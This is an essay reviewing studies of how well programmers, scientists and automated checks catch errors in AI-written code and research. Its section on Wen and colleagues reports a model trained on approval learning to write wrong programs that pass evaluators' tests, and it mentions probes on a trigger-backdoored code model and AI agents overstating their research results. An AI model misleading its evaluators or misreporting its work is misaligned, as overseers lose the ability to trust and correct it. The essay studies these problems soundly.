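In experiments, programmers judging AI-written code have missed roughly 30% to 50% of the errors, and most confidence signals are also poor at telling right code from wrong. But unlike physicians and lawyers, programmers can run the answer to see whether it works, and so can language models that review code. Recent models can keep false alarms low, though they still miss about half of the errors that get past a project's existing tests. Two studies from 2024 tested people and detectors on the same programs. Other comparisons have to combine separate studies.

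### Running the code

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes a program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbours. If the task is to find two numbers less than 0.5 apart, the program misses 1 and 1.2 in the list 1, 5, 1.2. A test with this list exposes the error, however good the code looks to a programmer and however confident the model was. The model gave the faulty program about the same average token probability as a correct one.

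A test only covers the behaviour its author thought of. The faulty program would pass a test that used the list 1, 1.2, 5, because the two close numbers are neighbours. Gaps like this are common even in well-known tests. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of reported problems in open-source software, with tests that people have screened for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, provides stronger tests for the same problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 AI-written patches (proposed changes to a program) that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6%.

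Tests can also reject good code. SWE-ABS derived its tests from each problem's official fix, so some require details missing from the problem report, such as the exact wording of a message. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had models fill in missing lines in real programs. Even when GPT-3.5 reproduced the original line exactly, the tests failed 6.9% of the time, because some depended on things like network conditions. Comparing each line with the original would have been a worse check, since about half of the lines that passed the tests differed from it.

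Code can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted, be open to misuse by an attacker, or be too hard for another programmer to maintain. So test results are a better reference answer than a panel's vote for judging whether code works, but they cover only part of what makes code good.

### How many errors programmers miss

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, so their hit rate was about 61%. When participants preferred a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they cited its thoroughness and articulate language.

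Those answers came from GPT-3.5, and errors now seem to be less common. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined long working sessions on a single codebase and found at least one inaccurate part in 23.0% of responses from Claude and 21.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex. About 10% of diagnoses of a bug's cause were wrong. Language models did the scoring, but their verdicts matched human ones on 93% to 98% of items, depending on the type of claim. Kabir and colleagues used different questions and a different definition of an error, so the fall from 52% is only a rough guide to how much models have improved.

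A model that makes fewer errors can still make ones that are hard to spot. Developers commonly train models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one rates highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can teach the model to write wrong answers that people approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

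Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they looked at how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a small model, based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

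Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Students' hit rate | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The training barely changed how often the programs were right, but students approved them 14 percentage points more often. Students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. Wrong programs had become better at passing the kind of test that students write. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the student's first test, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests that a student tried. The wrong programs were also harder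 to read, with more complex logic and fewer small, named functions, so students had to rely more on their tests.

The result is not so surprising, because the model had trained on simple tests and the students also used simple tests. It doesn't show that training on real ratings of code would have the same effect. But Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long passages, using rewards learned from people's judgements, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 points. The programming result is also statistically weaker because there were only ten evaluators, and none of them was a professional programmer yet.

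Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on the programming model, making this one of the few studies to test both human and automated checkers. After the training, the probe did little better than guessing, even with the best settings. The students were not far above guessing either, with a hit rate of 52% and an overall error rate of 46%. A similar probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. Deliberately trained faults, like the inserted errors discussed earlier, can make a detector look much better than it is on ordinary mistakes.

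However, the probing method was not a good test of what probes can do. The original version learned from a single pair of exchanges, in which a model answers yes or no when asked if it is a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network, but they don't describe training it on programs labelled right or wrong, which is how researchers usually build a probe for correctness.

### A larger experiment in 2026

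Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each judged ten assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so the errors were the models' own. Some researchers hope programmers will be able to check a model's short assertions instead of its long programs.

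The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, giving a false-alarm rate of 26% and a hit rate of 49%. Under the usual bell-curve model, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67. As with the dermatologists discussed earlier, averaging over people with different thresholds probably makes them look a little less skilled than they are.

In one example, a function returns the numbers that two lists share, each listed once. A wrong assertion counts a number twice if the first list contains it twice. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion spotted the error, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

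The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not their verdict was right. Programming experience and knowledge of Python didn't predict accuracy, but most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about more experienced programmers. Participants took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

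Explanations written by a model didn't help. The programmers were right 54% of the time when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions and 63% of the time with no explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. They were still more confident with the incomplete explanation (4.25 versus 3.99).

At work, programmers don't check code only by reading it. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), all 20 developers interviewed said they combine several quality control methods to find problems in AI-written code. They also often have the model write code in small steps that they can review one at a time. A survey about isolated assertions leaves out most of these checks, so it may understate how many errors programmers catch. But the students in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote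 after its training.

### Why an unlikely word is often not a bug

A detector based on token probability flags improbable tokens as a warning, but many improbable tokens in code are harmless. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) shows a program that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Programmers count positions from 0, but the model's code started at position 1 and moved two places at a time, so it looked only at odd positions.

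The program stores its running total in a variable called "sum_of_odd_elements", but "total", "result" or "s" would have worked just as well. Suppose the model gave the first token of that name a probability of 0.2, because so many other names would do, and gave the wrong starting position, 1, a probability of 0.95. A detector that uses the lowest token probability would then point to the name, even though renaming the variable wouldn't change what the program does. It would miss the bug, which can be fixed by changing the 1 to a 0.

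Averaging the token probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because easy tokens raise the average for right and wrong programs alike. The model can predict most brackets and keywords almost with certainty, as it can later uses of a name the program has already introduced.

Rathnasuriya and Yang ran four small open models on three collections of programming tasks and measured the average probability of the least certain tenth of the tokens in each program. In programs that passed their tests, this average was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and the tasks, so a correct program normally contains many tokens that the model was unsure about. Wrong programs usually had a slightly lower average, but for two of the models they had a higher average on BigCodeBench, a collection of harder tasks that use outside software libraries.

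Relying on confidence would have done harm in those two cases. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks overall, but none of its programs in the top quarter by average token probability passed. The same signal was useful on an easier collection, where CodeLlama's pass rate was 46% overall and 66% among the most confident tenth of programs, although that tenth contained only about 38 programs. A programmer would need to test the signal on similar tasks to know in advance whether it would help or harm.

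### How well confidence signals predict correct code

Spiess and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in its code matched how often the code was right. In an early result with GPT-3.5, only 52% of the completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests, compared with 33% of all lines. The probabilities were much too high, but they still gave some information about which lines were right.

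To separate the two, they used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for code that passes and 0 for code that fails:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knew only that 33% of lines pass, and always said 33%, would score 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22. The skill score shows how much a confidence signal improves on this:

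skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score from always stating the pass rate)

A perfect signal has a skill score of 1, and one that is no better than assuming the overall pass rate for every line has a score of 0. The average token probability for GPT-3.5's lines had a Brier score of 0.41, which gives a skill score of −0.87. A user would have done much better to ignore it and assume that a third of lines pass. Spiess and colleagues then used lines with known outcomes to convert the raw probabilities into more realistic ones, which raised the skill score to 0.08. Correcting the overconfidence in the model's expressed confidence raised its skill score from −0.92 to 0.00, which is still no better than using the pass rate.

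A skill score of 0.08 is low, but Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good seasonal forecast. The best result for converted token probabilities was 0.15, on a set of short programming exercises. But the conversion had to match the task. When the researchers fitted it to line completion and applied it to writing whole functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 on average.

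Newer results are better for some signals. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI and three Google models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a database query language. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the five models.

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
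| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Expressed confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

The lowest token probability did reasonably well on Python, so an improbable token is some evidence of an error, though many are harmless. Functional entropy, which Bouchard and colleagues introduce, was the best of these four signals in most cases. It adapts semantic entropy to code. The model writes ten more programs for the same problem, and a second language model groups those that would give the same output for every valid input.

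This grouping step is necessary because programs that look completely different can do the same thing, such as adding up a list with a loop or with a single built-in command. Programs that look nearly identical can also behave differently, like the versions that start at position 0 and position 1. Standard semantic entropy grouped programs with a model built for ordinary language, which put nearly all of them in one group. It therefore did little better than guessing in all but one of the 15 combinations of model and programming language.

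On medical questions, token probability worked better in more accurate models, but the Python results don't follow that pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the problems, the most of any model, but its average log-probability had the lowest AUROC, at 0.58. One possible reason is that it reasons before it answers, which can leave little uncertainty to measure in the program itself.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found weaker results than Bouchard and colleagues. None of the 17 signals they tested reached an AUROC of 0.70 on any of their four models. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which may explain part of the gap. Further training to follow instructions raised one model's confidence in its wrong programs, measured by average token probability, from 0.87 to 0.92, but didn't make confidence any better at separating right programs from wrong ones.

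### Hard problems and wrong programs

Some of these AUROCs may measure the difficulty of the problem instead of the quality of the program. If a collection contains both easy and very hard problems, a signal can score well simply by being lower on the hard ones. LiveCodeBench, Bouchard and colleagues' Python collection, has a wide range of difficulty, while their Java problems are mostly basic exercises. That might be one reason every signal did better on Python, though they suggest the cause is Java's repetitive structure.

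It is also unclear how far probes detect bugs rather than hard problems. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on the activations of open models as they wrote code. The best reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, higher than functional entropy in the study by Bouchard and colleagues, although the models were different. But *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt will pass. No code exists at that point, so part of a probe's success probably comes from detecting hard problems.

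Choosing between several programs for the same problem removes this advantage. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an earlier probe that, in its best results, picked the correct program out of four between 41% and 63% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so the probe had learned something about the programs themselves. It beat both token probability and expressed confidence but was often wrong.

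Ribeiro and colleagues tried to improve on it by varying how they built the probe, but no version was best everywhere. They also suspected that the training pairs were misleading, because the right and wrong programs differed in names and style as well as in the bug. So they made pairs that differed only in the error, by inserting small bugs into correct programs. On BigCodeBench, a probe trained on these pairs could tell them apart with high accuracy, but it was no better at choosing between programs that models had written. CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between inserted and natural errors in ordinary text.

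The programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues couldn't benefit from difficulty in this way, because each function in the collection had one correct and one wrong assertion. Their AUROC of about 0.67 is therefore better than it looks next to figures of 0.8 or 0.9 for detectors. To say which is better, we would need to test programmers and detectors on the same pairs.

Probes may be more useful after a test has failed. When Klassert's best probe ranked the lines of a program already known to be wrong, a faulty line was among its top three 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder without first knowing which programs were wrong. A programmer could run the tests first and then use the ranking to decide where to look. Researchers have tried a related idea with programmers, which is to highlight uncertain code.

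### Automated reviewers

Programmers have traditionally reviewed each other's patches before adding them to a project. AI now writes code faster than people can review it. Shen and colleagues cite data on more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each set of changes rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Many teams now also have a language model review patches.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's CriticGPT with contractors paid to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, then compared critiques of it, judging whether each one caught the inserted bug and whether it invented other bugs or complained about trivia. CriticGPT's critiques caught more bugs than the paid reviewers' did, but some described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs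 as it did alone, with fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

This is the most direct comparison between programmers and a detector, but the critic was a 2024 model, and inserted bugs may be easier for a model to find than its own mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested much newer reviewers on natural errors, giving three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were right according to the researchers' corrected labels, which were based mainly on the stronger tests. The reviewers could read the project's code and write and run their own tests. They also had an effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

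| Reviewer | Hit rate, low effort | Hit rate, medium effort | Hit rate, high effort | False-alarm rate | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% | 6–9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% | 6–20% | 0.8 cents |

At high effort, every reviewer caught about half of the wrong patches. Haiku, the cheapest reviewer, caught about as many as Opus but raised twice as many false alarms. At low effort, reviewers sometimes barely checked the patches. Opus accepted 18 without any reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

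In practice, far fewer than 55 in 90 patches would be wrong. About 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that base rate, about 66% of the patches that Opus rejects at high effort would be wrong. Its review costs 12 cents a patch and would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% with no reviewer to 91%, which still leaves one in 11 wrong.

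Running the reviewer again might not catch many more errors. Opus gave the same verdict both times on all 20 patches it reviewed twice, though with so few patches, the true share of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. By contrast, repeated runs of the cardiology verifier caught about twice as many errors as a single run.

Opus also seemed to have memorized many of the official fixes. Given only the problem report, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the report didn't contain. In reviews where this memory seemed decisive, Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Perhaps a patch that resembles the remembered fix looks right even when it differs in some detail, but those patches may also have been harder to judge. Either way, results on well-known projects may not apply to a company's private code.

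Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a code-review system, and their study included no human reviewers. The best available comparison is with the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, who had a similar hit rate of 49% but a false-alarm rate of 26%. The models had the advantage of being able to run code during a review, but the patches they reviewed had already passed one set of tests and so contained mostly subtle errors, which made their task harder. The comparison suggests that current automated reviewers are at least competitive with a programmer who reads code quickly. It provides little evidence of how they compare with an experienced programmer reviewing a patch to a project she has worked on for years.

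### What maintainers can find in code that passes

Maintainers, the programmers responsible for a project, have to decide what the project should do as well as whether a patch does it. The first decision affects even the apparently objective labels in the study by Shen and colleagues. They had a language model judge whether the original problem report required the behaviour that each wrong patch failed to provide. The answer was yes for only six of the 55 patches and no for 32, with most of the rest unclear. Some of the reviewers' supposed misses may therefore have been patches that a maintainer would accept. When the researchers left out the 32, the evidence that more effort helped the reviewers became inconclusive.

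A maintainer might also reject a patch that passes even the stronger tests. One reason is security, since attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java and found more high-risk security flaws in code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder than in code written by people. These models are older, and the current rate may be different.

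Confidence signals have rarely been tested on whether they catch security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that earlier work on confidence in code examined whether programs function correctly, not whether they are secure. If a model always builds a database query in the same unsafe way, all its samples will agree and functional entropy will be zero despite the flaw. Bouchard and colleagues warn that code with low functional entropy can still contain vulnerabilities. Having a model review the code may not catch them either, since Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy at detecting deliberately harmful security patches was only 55%.

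The evidence on design is more mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* found that the models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts and leftover debugging commands, but that people's code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. In the interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues*, three of the 20 developers compared AI-written faults to those of junior programmers, and three thought AI tools put finishing quickly ahead of finding a correct solution. None of these studies measured how many such faults maintainers catch before accepting a patch.

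Maintainers should have their clearest advantage over detectors when a model's code is based on a wrong reading of the request. Suppose a shop asks for a discount on orders over £100, meaning the price before delivery, but the model's code includes delivery in the total. If the same model also writes the tests, they will probably include delivery too, and the code will pass. All ten sampled programs may agree, and a reviewing model can't determine what the shop meant from the written request alone. A maintainer who has talked to the shop's owner might notice the mistake at once.

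## Can scientists and mathematicians judge AI research output better than automated judges?

Research often addresses questions nobody has answered, so there may be no guideline, court decision or test suite to check an answer against. Comparing scientists with automated judges then requires some other answer key, and the choice of key affects who does better. Language models beat neuroscientists at picking out published results, but they do far worse at predicting which research proposals experienced researchers prefer. In mathematics, a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but experts still have to decide whether it proves what people wanted to know.

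### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The test pairs each abstract with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result, for instance with the roles of two brain regions swapped or "decreases" changed to "increases". Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

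On the pairs written by neuroscientists, 171 human experts picked the true version 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts. Answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the topic were only 66.2% accurate. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers judged assertions with an AUROC of about 0.67. Accuracy on matched pairs is similar to an AUROC, so the neuroscientists did about as well as those programmers.

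Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models which version was true. They calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities counted as its confidence. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, so the model chooses the first with a confidence of 0.714.

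Because this confidence is not a probability, Luo and colleagues ranked the pairs by confidence, split them into 20 groups and compared the accuracy of each group. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence for every model and for the neuroscientists, who had rated their confidence with a slider. Luo and colleagues call both the models and the neuroscientists "calibrated", but they mean only that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, which is weaker than having a low calibration error.

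BrainBench may favour the models, because its false results are inserted errors, and detectors based on likelihood tend to do well on those. An edited sentence might also read a little less naturally than the original. When Luo and colleagues checked this by giving the models only the sentences that differed, the models did much worse, so most of their advantage must have come from relating the result to the rest of the abstract. They didn't need to read the abstract as a person would, though, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench.

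The answer key is also imperfect because it counts the published result as correct, and a single neuroscience study can be noisy and fail to replicate. A neuroscientist whose answer was marked wrong could occasionally have chosen the true result.

The models tested on BrainBench are now several generations old, and the method needs token probabilities, which users of the leading closed models can rarely get.

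### Adding a neuroscientist to a team of models

Different models tended to find the same pairs difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between the models' difficulties and the neuroscientists' was only 0.15. When two judges make different mistakes, the weaker one can still correct some of the stronger one's.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this using three Llama 2 models and 503 judgements by the neuroscientists. They used the pairs written by GPT-4 because the models' lead was smaller on those. A statistical model combined the neuroscientists' choices with the language models', giving more weight to more confident choices, so a confident neuroscientist could overrule a less confident model.

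Adding a neuroscientist improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and gave each judge's choices the same weight on every pair, teams with a neuroscientist no longer reliably beat teams of models alone. The neuroscientists' confidence ratings were therefore useful, even though their choices were less accurate than the models'.

No neuroscientist saw a model's choice before answering. The study shows that the two sets of judgements contain different information, but a person who sees a model's verdict might not combine it with their own as well as the study did. Yáñez and colleagues also avoided the strongest models, because adding a human judgement can't improve on a model that is never wrong. The benefit of combining judgements may therefore be smaller with the models of late 2026.

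### Proposals with no right answer

BrainBench can use a published result as its answer key, but a proposal for future research has no result yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the preferences of experienced researchers. It measures how well a model judges quality, not whether it detects factual errors. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have different priorities without having missed an error.

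Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

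| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion didn't change that. They clearly agreed only on preferences they felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

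On these pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. The 77% figure applies only to pairs on which a researcher had a firm opinion. On an ordinary pair of proposals, experts may have no consensus for a model to match.

Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 guessing models would reach about 60% fairly often. But Fable 5 may have some real ability, because it scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting and improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. Every other model, including several released later, scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

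Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt.

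A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made enough effort. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, and the reader noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The results are therefore best read as a comparison of quick judgments. With more time, the researchers might agree more often, and models that could look up earlier work might also do better.

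*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a proposal's methods are sound, which is closer to error detection than judging whether an idea is exciting. The researchers reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, which are still expert opinions.

### Faults that benchmark scores miss

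Experts may be more useful when they can check finished work against a standard they know well. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task in the latest round. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

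The index did not show that difference, possibly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. In the research tasks, the staff found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A report with these faults can still contain only true sentences, so a verifier that checks one claim at a time could pass it. The models also had some successes, such as when two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

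An expert can recognise when a result reflects a flaw in the experiment rather than the abilities of the models being tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A simple program could have counted the empty answers, but someone had to recognise that the experiment's design had caused them.

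The percentages measure how much of Epoch's standard the models' work met, not how many of its faults the staff found. The staff may have missed some faults, and another organisation might weigh the same faults differently.

Hong also reports that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for using a model to judge its own research. Stronger models may not solve it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. *TASTE* avoids much of this problem because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

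An experiment can settle some disputes about research results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a method for training models. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement from a recent human method that they had never seen. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". Anyone with enough computing power can check such a claim by training a model with the new method and measuring the improvement, without relying on the agents' account or an expert's opinion of it.

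### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked even more reliably. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to verify it. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. Unless the kernel has a bug, it will reject an invalid proof, however persuasive the proof looks. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which a set of tests for computer code can't.

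A rejected proof is harder to interpret. Lean can't check a proof written in prose, so someone first has to translate it into Lean's formal language. If the translation fails, the argument may be wrong, or it may be right but skip a step that any mathematician could fill in.

Formal checking matters most when a proof is too long to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Linford (2026) writes in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages and that mathematicians reported that the Lean code compiled. Reading the draft at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years, so no expert reader can compete with a proof checker on a task like that.

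The expert still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where its value is 0. It states that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone wrote the statement in Lean but mistakenly limited it to zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because there are no such zeros. Lean would accept an easy proof of it, even if the theorem were named "Riemann hypothesis".

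Some mistakes are less obvious because Lean's conventions can differ from those on paper. Its standard library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. An expert has to read the final statement and any new definitions it uses, and check that the proof doesn't depend on extra axioms, which Lean can list automatically. For a famous theorem about standard objects, this might mean reading a few lines instead of thousands of pages.

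Checking whether formal definitions are correct can take much more judgement when they are new or disputed. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Lean can check the steps, so the physicists are needed mainly to judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory correctly. A second opinion from physicists OpenAI didn't choose would be more useful than running Lean again.

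Experts also have to determine which question a proof answers. To solve the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, mathematicians must construct the theory rigorously and prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. A valid proof of only one part would leave the prize problem unsolved. Lean can confirm a theorem about Yang–Mills theory, but someone who understands the prize problem must judge how much of it the theorem solves.

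## Do flags help experts find more errors?

Experts and detectors often miss different errors, so an expert who can see a detector's flags might catch more than either would alone. Suppose an expert and a detector each find 60% of the errors in a set of answers. If they find errors independently and the expert acts on every correct flag, together they catch 84%. If the detector flags only the errors the expert would have found anyway, they still catch 60%, though the expert may find them sooner. Few researchers have tested this with working professionals, and most of their experiments have been small.

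### Highlighting doubtful code

Many improbable tokens in code are harmless. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting improbable tokens still helps programmers. They gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short Python exercises, each with a solution written in 2022 by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Every solution contained errors, and participants had ten minutes per exercise to fix them. They could run the code and a set of tests as often as they liked.

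Each programmer worked on three solutions. One had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below about 0.69, and one had highlights on code that programmers were likely to edit. To identify that code, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same solutions, six per exercise, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text.

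| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per exercise | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Participants who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit. Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with these probability-based ones, but their advantage over programmers with no highlights fell just short of statistical significance. The time limit may have hidden part of this advantage, since many participants without useful highlights were still working when time ran out. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

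One solution shows why the probability-based highlights failed. Codex used "end" as a keyword, which Python doesn't have, wrote "true" and "false" without capitals, and gave the function the wrong name. The probability-based highlights missed all of this but marked the word "def", which was correct. In another exercise, the tests failed only because of an extra "0". The edit-based highlights marked only that character, while the probability-based ones marked several correct words. One participant said of the probability-based highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

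The participants' edits support the same conclusion. Without highlights, programmers changed 21% of all tokens and 23% of the improbable ones, so low probability was a poor guide to which code needed work. They changed 47% of the tokens that the edit-based method would have marked, and highlighting those tokens raised the figure to 65%. The published averages imply that programmers changed about 13% of the remaining tokens whether or not they saw the edit-based highlights, so the highlights don't seem to have made them neglect the rest of the code.

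The flags were based on fixes other programmers had already made to the same code, so these results show what good flags could do rather than how well a detector works. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general detector could learn from records of programmers' edits, but they didn't build one.

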